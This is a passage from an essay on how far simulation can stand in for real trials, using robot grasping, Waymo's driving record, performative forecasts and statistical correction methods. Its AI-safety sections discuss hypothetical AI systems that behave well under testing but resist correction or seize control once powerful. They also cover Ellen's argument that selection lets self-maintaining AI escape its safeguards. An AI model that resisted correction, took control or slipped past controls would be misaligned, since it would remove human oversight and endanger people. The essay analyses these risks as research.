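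Lee's main example is Waymo. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. Lee observed that the cars still handled unusual traffic poorly, had trouble following directions from police officers and firefighters, and did not carry passengers on freeways. He blamed this partly on how hard it is to simulate people. To predict exactly how an officer will direct traffic, a program would have to simulate the officer's brain.

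Lee thinks rockets are hard to simulate for another reason, even though they have no brains. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to leave things out, and they need to know how rockets fail before they can tell what is safe to leave out. An engineer who knows that fuel may slosh in the tank can add sloshing to the simulator, but could equally well fix the tank. The simulator will still be missing the failures nobody has thought of, which matter most.

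This is a good argument against relying on simulation alone, but it overstates how often failures come as a surprise. In 2007 SpaceX lost its second Falcon 1 rocket to sloshing propellant, although its engineers had listed sloshing among the risks. A simulator can help engineers judge whether a risk they have already identified will cause a failure, and it can find combinations of known faults that nobody had considered together.

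Lee's third example is a Chinese simulation of an invasion of Taiwan, which would need to include Taiwan's hidden weapons, the morale of soldiers on both sides and American public opinion. No AI system could deduce these from first principles, and China can't stage practice invasions to collect the data. The 20-year formula helps least here because there have been no comparable events. Military planners can still use a simulation to discard plans that fail under every assumption they consider plausible, just as the team could choose the light grip without knowing p.

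One reader who replied on Understanding AI accepted that even a superintelligence would need outside data for its simulations, and disagreed with Lee only about how much it could get out of them. The data-processing inequality doesn't settle that disagreement, because it limits the information in the data, not how much of that information people currently manage to use.

### Waymo's record since 2023

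Lee wrote that Waymo's software did not seem to have reached superhuman driving ability, even though its cars crashed less often than human drivers. The crash record is now much stronger. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. That comparison excludes freeways.

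An independent study found a smaller reduction in crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American non-profit funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the rate of crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police was 68% below the human rate. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

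So on ordinary city streets, Waymo's cars probably do avoid crashes better than the average person. Deaths are harder to judge because fatal crashes happen only about once every 100 million miles. By the same calculation as for the glaze, even a record of no fatal crashes in 271 million miles would only show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. Billions of simulated miles can't lower that limit unless Waymo has other evidence that its simulator reproduces fatal crashes accurately. David Zuby of the IIHS told Lee in 2023 that many fatal crashes are "completely bizarre", and that driverless cars may fail in ways that people don't.

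Lee's claim about freeways went out of date and then became true again. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov as saying that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Waymo paused these rides in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The company recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July.

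On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it is continuing freeway tests with specialists at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

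The claim about police officers is still partly true. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes two November recalls, one of which concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. This fault is narrower than being unable to follow directions, and Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

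Waymo changed its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations under investigation happened after that change, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March 2026.

This record supports Lee's general view better than it supports the argument about future events. Construction zones, traffic police and school buses are common, and anyone could have listed them in 2009, when the project began. The hard part seems to be getting the details right, such as where a closed lane begins or what an officer will do next. Over the same period, real driverless miles grew from 7.1 million in the 2023 study to 271 million. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of the improvement came from those miles and how much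 from simulation.

### Generated floods and a real one

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026), published in February, introduced a learned simulator intended to fill gaps in Waymo's driving records. The simulator builds on Genie 3, DeepMind's video-trained world model, which Waymo trained further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different action. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road, snow on palm trees and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

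These scenes weaken the argument in cases where an event is new to one company but others have recorded it. Waymo's fleet may never have recorded an elephant, but other people have filmed plenty of them, and Genie 3 brings some of that footage into D. However, few of those videos show how an elephant reacts when a car brakes in front of it, so a simulator could draw the animal perfectly and still have it stand still when a real one would charge.

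Waymo's announcement says that simulating such events prepares its cars for them, but it gives no results comparing the cars' behaviour in generated scenes with their behaviour in real ones. That comparison would be hard to make for elephants and tornadoes, but floods are common enough to make it possible.

On 20 April 2026, about two months after Waymo showed its simulated flood, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the cars could slow down but fail to stop after detecting standing water on faster roads.

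Nothing published connects this failure to the new simulator. Waymo may not have used it to test that version of the software, or may have tested only slow residential streets like the one in its example. But the case shows that generating a flood is only the first step. Developers also have to simulate the right kind of flood with the car moving at the right speed, score the car's response correctly, and change the software if it fails. The car had apparently recognised the water, so it needed to make a better decision about what to do next. Simulated runs could have helped with that if they correctly showed what deep water does to a moving car.

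### Behaviour that tests cannot reach

In AI safety, the argument applies to situations that testers can't create. Developers can stage many situations before they release an AI system, but if its behaviour depends on an event they can't fake convincingly, no number of tests will show what it does after that event. The glaze formula covers this case too. After 20 observations with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, and with no observations it could be anything up to 100%.

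Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI gaining real power is an event that cannot be sampled in advance. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods. In the first, called Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so developers can test it and survive their mistakes. In the second, called After, it is strong enough to kill everyone and to resist correction. A safety method has to work After, but developers can test it only Before.

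They compare this to choosing a dictator. Suppose a country wants to know whether Bob would abuse absolute power, and makes him mock dictator of a small town to find out. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a simulated test, in which developers convince a weak system that it has a real chance to take over and see what it does. But a system that falls for this is less capable than the one developers are worried about, and a system that has been told about a weapon is in a different situation from one that has built it. Developers could use a theory of how AI systems think to argue that the test is similar enough to a real chance to take over. But that theory would be untested in the real case, and the systems may change a good deal as they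 become more capable.

The argument shows that the most important behaviour goes unobserved, which is a serious problem, but not that the behaviour will be bad. Evidence from Before is still useful. If Bob takes bribes as mock dictator, the country knows not to promote him, and if he behaves well, it knows he isn't the kind of person who abuses even a little power under supervision. How much more the evidence shows depends on how similar the two situations are, and people who disagree about the danger of advanced AI often disagree about that similarity.

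Real trials can't settle the matter either. If a team training a robot to grasp mugs distrusts its simulator, it can test the real robot and learn from the mugs it drops. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the stakes, a real trial of a very powerful system is itself the event developers need to predict. A failure would kill everyone, so there could be no second trial. This makes simulation more attractive, because developers can run another simulation after one ends in disaster.

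Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, suggests doing this on a large scale in the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*. He proposes testing the program that trains an AI system instead of the finished system. Developers would build many simulated worlds, each with its own inhabitants and training data. In each world they would run the whole training program, release the resulting system there, and watch what happened over the long term. They would also define failure for each world, such as the system taking control or someone using it to destroy everyone.

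This answers part of the objection about Before and After. A system could gain real power over everything in its simulated world, and developers would observe what it did afterwards. Developers would not have to convince a system trained on real data that a fake world was real, because each system would have learned only from its own world. The system eventually trained for real use would differ from the simulated ones, and they would differ from each other, but all of them would come from the same training program.

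Kalai adds a statistical guarantee. Suppose the worlds are independent draws from some distribution, and the training program fails in a fraction ε of all the worlds in it. The probability that n sampled worlds show no failure is then

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The calculation is the same as in the glaze example, with worlds in place of years. If no failure occurs in 20 worlds, developers can rule out failure rates above 14% at 95% confidence. About 300 worlds without a failure would lower the limit to 1%, and about 3 million would lower it to one in a million. Each world requires its own data and a full training run. Kalai acknowledges that the proposal is expensive as it stands and that he has not written a paper on it.

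The guarantee covers the real world only if the real world could plausibly be another draw from the same distribution as the simulated worlds. Kalai states this condition, which is the hardest to meet. As with domain randomisation, varying the worlds doesn't help if all of them leave out the same feature of ours. Developers would probably also have to make the simulated worlds much simpler than the real one, and a system trained in a simple world may never become capable enough to show the behaviour that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

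Kalai responds that a broad range of worlds is still better than a single simulation, which guarantees nothing if it is wrong. That seems right, especially for finding bad training programs. If a program produced systems that seized control in 30 of 300 worlds, developers would have a strong reason not to use it, unless they could trace the failures to faults in the simulators. Passing in all 300 would be much weaker evidence that a program was safe, because a flaw shared by all the simulated worlds could hide the same failure in each one.

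## Simulating a world that contains the simulator

More data would help with most of the problems described so far, but some would remain even if the grasping team had a perfect record of everything that has ever happened to a mug. Its simulator would still be smaller than the world it runs in, so it would have to leave things out. In general, it could not fully predict its own behaviour in advance. People or rivals who saw its predictions might also act differently because of them. Remmelt Ellen's *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* (2025) argues from limits like these that nobody could keep a self-maintaining AI under control.

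### A simulator smaller than its world

A 300-gram mug contains about 10²⁵ atoms. Storing one bit about each would take more than a trillion terabytes, and that memory would also be made of atoms. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If a full description of the world takes n + k bits, each state of the memory must represent 2ᵏ states of the world on average, however much data the team collects.

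Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call the general idea the big world hypothesis. In a talk summarised by Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, Javed argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent would lack the capacity to represent the best policy, even with infinite data.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company the two have founded, Sutton says that "any simulation of [the world] is microscopic". His examples of what simulations miss include the wear in a robot's motors and the thoughts of other people. The interviewer objects that some newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replies that their engineers must have rebuilt the simulators several times after finding gaps with the real world. He would rather have the agent learn a model from its own experience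 and correct the model when it is wrong. Sutton's Dyna already worked this way in 1990. They therefore object to simulators that only people can correct, not to learning in simulation as such.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the idea by making the agent part of the computation that makes up its world. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet patterns in the grid can carry out any computation. One of those patterns could be a learning agent. It would occupy a finite number of cells, so however large it was, there would be some behaviour it could not produce.

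They also prove that an agent in their setting does worse if it stops learning, but this result depends on an unusual goal, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given the past)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. An agent scores highly on interactivity if its behaviour is complex but its own experience makes that behaviour predictable. Nobody can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues estimate interactivity by comparing the errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning. If the second predictor stops learning, the errors are identical and the score is zero by definition. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a good grasping policy would perform worse if it stayed fixed.

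*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two properties for a simulator meant to present agents with a big world. Extra capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any limited size should never stop learning. The grasping team could use the first property to check its task. If a world model twice the size doesn't rank policies any better, and a shortage of data isn't the reason, the task is not big in this sense.

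A simulator can also leave out almost everything and still be good enough for selection. Most of the mug's atoms have no separate effect on whether the hand lifts it. The team's possible loss depends on the errors in the simulated success rates, not on how many atoms the simulator ignores. The big world hypothesis implies that there will be some error on a big enough task, but it doesn't specify how large.

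### Predicting the predictor

A simulator that included everything would also have to include itself. *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) points out that an agent modelling its whole environment in every detail would need a self-model as big as the agent, leaving no room for a model of anything else.

A simulator that has to predict its own operation may also lack the time to do so. Suppose a computer carries out a billion steps per second and has one second to predict everything that will happen in the next ten seconds, including its own operation. It would have to work out the result of ten billion of its own steps in one billion steps. This is easy if the computer is going to sit idle, but in general there is no shortcut.

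The physicist David Wolpert proved limits that would apply even to a computer with unlimited speed and memory. His proofs, published in 2001 and 2008, rely on very few assumptions about physics and hold even in a world that is finite, deterministic and free of chaos. In the 2008 paper, a device has a setting that determines which question it works on, and it eventually displays yes or no. In Wolpert's sense, the device can answer a question only if some setting guarantees the right answer in every possible history of the world in which the device has that setting.

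No device can then correctly answer the question "Will this device display no?" about itself, because both yes and no would be wrong.

A similar argument covers two devices, A and B, provided that any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. Suppose each could predict the other. Somebody could then set A to display whatever B will display, and set B to display the opposite of whatever A will display. If both were right,

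A = B and B = not A

which is impossible. So at most one of them can have a guarantee of predicting the other. If two trading firms each run a simulator of the other, at least one firm can't be certain of what its rival will do.

Wolpert's result applies only to a guarantee that covers every yes-or-no question about the other device and holds without exception. A simulator that is right about most questions, or that never has to answer questions about itself, may still be very useful. The grasping team can leave its simulator out of the simulated kitchen, because the simulator runs in a distant data centre and doesn't affect how a mug slips.

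Leaving the simulator out of the simulated world is harder if the robot consults it while working. WEAVER, the world model described earlier, could simulate four possible moves before the robot made one. Testing that robot in simulation would therefore mean simulating five moves for each one it makes, the four it considers and the one it carries out. If the robot in each imagined move also considered four moves first, the total would be 21, and another level would bring it to 85. In practice, the developers stop at the first level, so the robot's plans don't account for the planning it will do later.

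### Forecasts that change the traffic

Drivers, unlike mugs, can read a forecast and change what they do in response. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that change what they predict.

Suppose an app forecasts a delay of f minutes on a bridge, and a longer forecast makes more drivers avoid the bridge. The actual delay is then

delay = 60 − 0.5f

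A forecast of 60 minutes causes a delay of 30. The only forecast that comes true is 40 minutes, the solution of f = 60 − 0.5f. If the developers retrain the app every night to match that day's delay, the forecasts run 60, 30, 45, 37.5, 41.25 and so on. They converge on 40 because each one is half as far from it as the one before.

Now suppose drivers react more strongly, and the delay is 60 − 1.5f. The forecast that comes true is now 24. If the app starts at 20, nightly retraining produces forecasts of 30, 15, 37.5, 3.75 and 54.4, each half again as far from 24 as the one before. The formula then gives a negative delay, which in reality would be zero, and the forecasts would go on swinging between 0 and 60. More accurate measurements of each day's delay wouldn't help, because the next forecast changes the delay again.

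Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for retraining to settle down. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of the data once people have reacted to that model. Retraining chooses new settings that minimise the average loss on D(θ). The condition uses three numbers:

- ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in θ.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the settings change.
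- μ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the settings, and has to be above zero.

If the developers retrain two different models, then

distance between the new models ≤ (εβ/μ) × distance between the old models

When ε is less than μ/β, each round brings the models closer together. Retraining then converges from any starting point to a single model, which is the best fit to the data it causes. In the traffic example with squared error, β and μ are equal, so ε must be below 1, which is true for a reaction of 0.5 but not 1.5. Retraining can still converge when the condition fails, but Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which it doesn't.

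The traffic can still be predictable when the forecasts fail to converge. In the stronger case, developers who moved the forecast only 20% of the way towards the latest delay would halve its distance from 24 each night, and a 40% move would bring it to 24 in one step. But to choose the size of the move, they need to know roughly how strongly drivers react to the forecast. They couldn't learn this from a year of records with the same forecast every day, so they would have to publish different forecasts and see what happened.

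Sometimes no published forecast can come true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a correct one always exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and stays within fixed limits. But suppose the delay is 10 minutes whenever the app forecasts more than 30, because everyone avoids the bridge, and 50 minutes otherwise. Then any forecast the app published would be wrong. A city planner with a good simulator could still predict the delay in either case, provided the prediction stayed private.

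The forecast that comes true may also not score best in selection. In the milder case, a forecast of 40 minutes comes true, while a forecast of 80 minutes leads to a delay of only 20. If developers selected the forecasts that led to the shortest delays, they would end up with an app that exaggerates.

Policies can change people's behaviour in the same way. If a driverless car always brakes for pedestrians, people may learn to step out in front of it. A simulator fitted to pedestrians who had never encountered such a car would miss this. A small real trial would probably miss it too, because a few test cars wouldn't change anyone's habits.

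Rivals react deliberately and can exploit a policy they can predict. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses as soon as the opponent notices, while one who chooses at random, with equal chances for each option, breaks even on average against anyone. In any two-player game with finitely many moves, where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy guarantees a minimum average result whatever the opponent does. A program can look for such a strategy by playing against itself, without predicting any particular rival. The guarantee covers only moves within the game's rules, so it doesn't help a military planner whose enemy has a weapon that the simulation leaves out.

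### A population of parts

Ellen, who draws on the work of his mentor Forrest Landry, applies the idea of reacting systems to an AI that sustains itself without human help. Such an AI would run its own mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations, and Ellen doesn't expect anyone to build one in the next few years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts named after the theory, concludes that over the long term evolutionary pressure would lead such systems to make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, and that the only way to be safe is not to build them.

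Ellen's argument has five steps:

1. The AI's parts wear out, so it has to keep producing new ones.
2. The parts vary in their hardware as well as their software. Variants that are better at getting themselves maintained or copied become more common, which is selection.
3. To keep the results safe for people, a controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate its effects, compare them with some standard, and correct them.
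4. The controller can't compute most of the effects in advance.
5. So selection escapes control. Machines need different physical conditions from people, and the changes that favour the machines eventually kill everyone.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. His argument is about evolution as people usually think of it, among many competitors. Ellen's claim also covers a single AI with no rivals, because selection would act on its parts. To deny this, Ellen writes, someone would have to assume that none of its quadrillions of variants ever had the slightest advantage. That seems right, although it shows only that some selection would occur.

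The fourth step relies on limits like those described above. The controller's sensors can't register every microscopic difference between chips, and its memory can't hold a full model of the world. A controller that could keep up with the AI would have to be a self-maintaining AI as well, so it would need a controller of its own. The AI's actions also change the world, and the changed world determines what the AI learns next. Ellen adds that failures compound over the five tasks of control. For example, if each task succeeded for 90% of the effects that reached it, all five would succeed for only 59% of effects.

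Selection could also act on the controls. Ellen compares them with the human immune system, which evolution preserves because it helps people to survive and have children. A safety system that people impose on an AI protects people rather than the AI, and may use up some of the AI's energy or materials. Parts of the AI that escaped the system would then spread faster. Harmful effects that the system caught would disappear, leaving the ones it couldn't catch.

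He expects those effects to be lethal because hardware and bodies have very different needs. Making a chip involves melting silicon at about 1,400°C, and finished hardware can survive a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can. Most changes that would help machines spread would therefore create conditions in which people cannot live.

### Redundancy, fixed controllers and slow selection

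Readers of the essay replied that an AI could protect itself against unwanted change. One suggested that it could keep several copies of its code and repair any that differed from the majority. This works very well for random errors. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, the majority of three independent copies will be wrong about three times in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about one in 10¹⁷.

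Ellen accepts that comparing copies can correct a flipped bit. But he objects that a perfect copy of a program may still do harm in a situation its designers didn't foresee, and that newly learned code has no trusted original to compare it with. Hardware variation is another difficulty, because copying a file can't restore a worn factory.

The same reader proposed making the controller permanent. A core with fixed goals would direct machines that could adapt but were not autonomous, so the core could learn new facts without changing its aims. Ellen argues in the essay that a controller has to keep learning to predict a changing world, and that learning exposes it to selection. But a controller can learn without changing every part of itself. For example, the grasping team can refit its world model every week and keep the same test for a successful grasp.

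Keeping the standard fixed while the model changes can fail. Levy and colleagues found that retraining the encoder made their fixed reward and value models useless. An AI with permanent goals would face the same problem whenever it changed how it represents the world.

The reader also suggested that an AI that expected its values to drift could destroy itself on a schedule so that people could start a fresh copy. This would limit how long selection had to act, but people would still need to be able to build and run the replacement.

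Another reader agreed that a very large system would drift towards self-propagation given enough time, but thought that if selection were weak and the AI were very good at preventing errors, the effect might be too small to measure before the Sun dies. Ellen replied that artificial evolution would be much faster than biological evolution, because software copies itself in milliseconds, factories can make hardware in weeks, and the AI would start with abilities taken from people. He estimates that human extinction would take no more than hundreds of years.

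He does not calculate how fast selection would act, and says that doing so is beyond his expertise. His supporting estimate extends a thousand-year trend in energy use until waste heat makes the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead. This argument is about economic growth and would also apply to a civilisation with no self-maintaining AI.

How long selection takes depends heavily on the missing number, the length of a generation. Ellen quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate that a gene with a 3% advantage takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. That is 3,840 years if a generation is the five-year life of a chip, but about 15 years if it is a weekly software update. Ellen objects that no variant keeps a steady 3% advantage, because its effects depend on its surroundings. The sickle-cell gene, for example, protects people where malaria is common and only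 does harm elsewhere. But a changing advantage also makes his own estimate of hundreds of years harder to support.

### When incomplete control is enough

Ellen acknowledges that all control is incomplete and asks whether the achievable control exceeds what is necessary. He gives good reasons to think that a controller would miss most physical effects, but says much less about how many it would need to catch.

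Suppose a harmful variant has an advantage of s per generation, and the controller removes a fraction d of its copies each time. Compared with ordinary parts, its numbers change in each generation by a factor of

(1 + s)(1 − d)

The variant dies out if d is greater than s/(1 + s). With a 3% advantage, the controller has to remove only about 3% of the copies per generation. If it catches 10%, the variant declines by about 7% per generation. Even a variant that doubles every generation will decline if the controller removes more than half of its copies each generation.

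The calculation assumes that every copy is equally likely to be caught. Ellen would reply that selection favours variants the controller can't detect, for which d is zero. A controller that catches 99% of known faults may therefore have no effect on the fault that spreads. This is the same problem as model exploitation, with the controller's checks in place of the simulator, and it is the most serious part of his argument.

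Some corrections don't require detection, though. Suppose the AI erases all its software every 100 generations and reinstalls it from a trusted copy. An undetectable variant that starts at one part in a million with a 3% advantage would reach only about 19 parts in a million before the next reset removed it. The AI would also lose whatever it had learned since the trusted copy was made. If it kept some of that learning, it might keep the variant too, so better protection would mean slower learning. Ellen defines a fully autonomous AI as one that keeps learning, which rules out the safest option of never updating the trusted copy.

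Control also doesn't require computing every effect in advance. For the mug balanced on its rim, the predicted position could be more than a metre out after 50 steps. If the robot looks at the mug at every step and removes half of the error carried over from the previous step, the total error never exceeds about 2.2 mm, even though the robot still can't predict the mug's position 50 steps ahead.

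Feedback of this kind fails if the controller notices the harm too late or can't undo it, and nobody can undo human extinction. But an AI that was making the Earth uninhabitable over centuries would change things that are easy to measure, such as temperature and atmospheric oxygen. The controller could respond to those changes without tracing them to a particular chip. It would still need enough power to stop the AI's factories, and Ellen's comparison with the immune system gives a reason to worry that selection would have weakened that power by then.

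Whether control fails depends on how fast selection erodes the safeguards and how fast the controller can repair them. Ellen gives neither rate, so his conclusion that control must fail doesn't follow from the limits on prediction alone.

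## How simulated and real trials are combined

A team that distrusts its simulator can still use the simulated results, because a few real trials will show how far off they are. The team can also use real trials to choose between the policies that do best in simulation and to retrain the simulator.

### Correcting a simulated success rate

Suppose the grasping team simulates one policy on 10,000 mugs and gets a success rate of 90%. It then runs the policy on 60 real mugs and simulates each trial from the same starting position as the real one. The policy succeeds on 42 of the mugs in reality (70%) and 51 in the simulator (85%). The simulator overestimates the success rate on these mugs by 15 points, so the team subtracts 15 from 90 and estimates the true rate at 75%.

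The real trials alone would have given 70%. The corrected figure is higher because the 60 mugs happened to be hard ones, which the simulator scored five points below its average for all mugs. In general, if R̄ is the average real score, S̄ₚ the average simulated score on the same mugs and S̄ the simulator's average over many mugs,

estimate = R̄ + β(S̄ − S̄ₚ)

The example uses a weight β of 1. For any β chosen in advance, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the simulator is, as long as both sets of mugs are random samples of the mugs the robot will meet. Statisticians call S a control variate. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

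The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the real and simulated scores of the same trial. With unlimited simulated runs, S̄ has no sampling error, and n paired trials give

variance = (σ_R² − 2βρσ_Rσ_S + β²σ_S²)/n

where σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores. The best weight is β = ρσ_R/σ_S, which leaves

variance = (1 − ρ²)σ_R²/n

With real trials alone, the variance of the estimate is σ_R²/n. Adding simulated trials lets the team reach the same precision with a fraction 1 − ρ² of the real trials. The table applies this to the roughly 1,900 real trials per policy needed to tell a 90% success rate from an 88% one.

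| Correlation between paired trials | Real trials saved | Real trials still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1,729 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 1,216 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 361 |
| 0.995 | 99% | 19 |

A moderately good simulator therefore reduces the number of real trials needed by only about a third, and a hundredfold reduction requires a simulator that is almost never wrong about an individual trial. The last row is optimistic, because 19 trials are too few to establish that the correlation is 0.995.

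### Why the simulator has to be right trial by trial

The correlation in the table is across paired trials of one policy, whereas studies report correlations across policies, such as the 0.88 that Yin and colleagues measured for 18 of them. The two can differ greatly. A simulator could give every policy exactly the right success rate but decide the outcome of each grasp at random. Its correlation across policies would be 1, but its correlation across paired trials would be 0 because it contains no information about which mugs are hard, so the correction wouldn't reduce the number of real trials needed. If the team knew that the simulator's rates were right, it wouldn't need real trials, but it can't know that without running some.

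Randomness in the real trials also limits the paired correlation. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on half of all mugs and 50% of the time on the other half. Even if a simulator gave both rates exactly, its output would have a correlation of only 0.44 with the outcomes of single real grasps, and would save 19% of real trials. If it gave one simulated success or failure per mug instead, the correlation would be 0.19 and the saving under 4%.

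For this reason, Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated runs for every real starting position, each from a slightly different point within a 2 cm square. They compared real and simulated scores on 60 objects at a time. For a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested on other objects, the paired correlation was 0.72 and the method saved just over 25% of hardware trials. For π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved just over 20%.

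The formula would allow savings of 52% and 35%. Badithela and colleagues saved less, partly because they fixed β at 1. With that setting, simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do, which requires a correlation above 0.5 when the two kinds of score are equally spread out. They also used confidence intervals that are valid for small samples, which are wider than the usual approximate ones. In their tests with two simulators, the approximate intervals sometimes missed the true average more often than they should have.

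Leaving out the hardest of π₀'s four starting positions lowered the correlation from 0.59 to about −0.05. This made the simulator useless for this purpose, even though the policy, simulator and objects were the same. π₀ mostly succeeded from the three easier positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the few differences that remained. A team with a very good policy will often have this problem, since most of the policy's failures may come from small accidents.

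Driving data can give much higher correlations. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator and compared how close the car came to another vehicle in each version. At intersections the correlation was 0.995, probably because the recorded traffic largely determines that distance. With 138 paired drives, they got an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone would have given. That is a sixfold saving, not a hundredfold one, because they had only 781 further simulated drives. With k further runs, the remaining fraction of the variance is

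1 − ρ²k/(k + n)

so even a perfect simulator could have improved on 138 drives by a factor of only 6.7.

The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed, where the correlation was 0.07. Luo and colleagues used 50 of their 200 paired trials to train a small network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 trials could no longer count towards the estimate, and the variance fell by only 6%. Luo and colleagues equate the improvement to 38% more real tests. That figure seems to leave out the trials used for training, since variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials and a 6% reduction is therefore equivalent to about 6% more trials.

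Pairing real trials with simulated ones is often impractical, because simulating a real grasp from the same start requires knowing exactly where the mug was, which may take a motion-tracking system. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a network to predict success from a photograph of the starting scene. For a block-stacking task, the network learned from 5,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones. The researchers then photographed 200 more arrangements without running the robot, averaged the network's predictions for them, and corrected that average with the real results. Each real result used in the correction has to come from a trial that the network did not train on, or the network will look more accurate than it is.

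This reduced the variance in the stacking task for every way of splitting the data. The paper's largest reduction, 38.4%, came from a driving test that used a detailed simulation in place of the real world.

A correction measured on one policy may not suit another. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline world model showed failed grasps as completed ones, and the line fitted to its scores was

simulated rate = 0.919 × true rate + 8.7 points

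A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would score about one point too high, and one that succeeds 10% of the time about eight points too high. (The true rates come from the RoboTwin simulator.) If the team measured the bias on its best policy and subtracted it from the other policies' scores, the bad ones would still be rated too high.

### Simulating many policies and testing a few

The team has 1,000 policies and can't run even 60 paired trials of each. Staged selection uses the simulator to pick a shortlist and real trials to pick the winner. The table compares three ways of choosing a policy, assuming, as before, that true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between simulated and true scores across policies is r, and the figures are approximate.

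| Method | Winner's true success rate, r = 0.87 | Winner's true success rate, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses from all 1,000 | 78% | 66% |
| 20 policies drawn at random, 100 real trials each | 67% | 67% |
| Simulator shortlists 20, 100 real trials each | 80% | 77% |

Running 2,000 real trials adds about two points when the simulator is good and eleven when it is poor. With the poor simulator, though, the best policy has only about a 30% chance of making the shortlist.

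Real trials matter much more if the simulator has bugs. In the earlier example, when one policy in 1,000 exploited a bug, the simulator's top-ranked policy succeeded only 35% of the time on average. Running real trials on a shortlist of 20 would still raise that to about 80%, because the first few trials would expose the policy that exploited the bug and the team could choose one of the other 19.

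Luck still inflates the winner's score in those real trials, by about four points at r = 0.87. The team should test the winner on fresh mugs before it quotes a success rate, and it can use paired trials to make that estimate more precise.

A fixed shortlist wastes trials on policies that soon turn out to be poor. Multi-fidelity optimisation decides after each result what to test next, and whether to test it in the simulator or on the robot. In 2000 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a statistical model that links a cheap test to an expensive one:

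real score of x = a × simulated score of x + δ(x)

Here x describes the candidate, a is a constant, and δ is the simulator's remaining error, which is assumed to be similar for similar candidates. One real trial of a light grip therefore gives information about other light grips. The program can then pick the test with the highest expected improvement for the time it takes. A real trial, which takes 74 seconds, is worthwhile when a policy might be the best and its δ is uncertain, but not when the policy would lose under any plausible value of δ.

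### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

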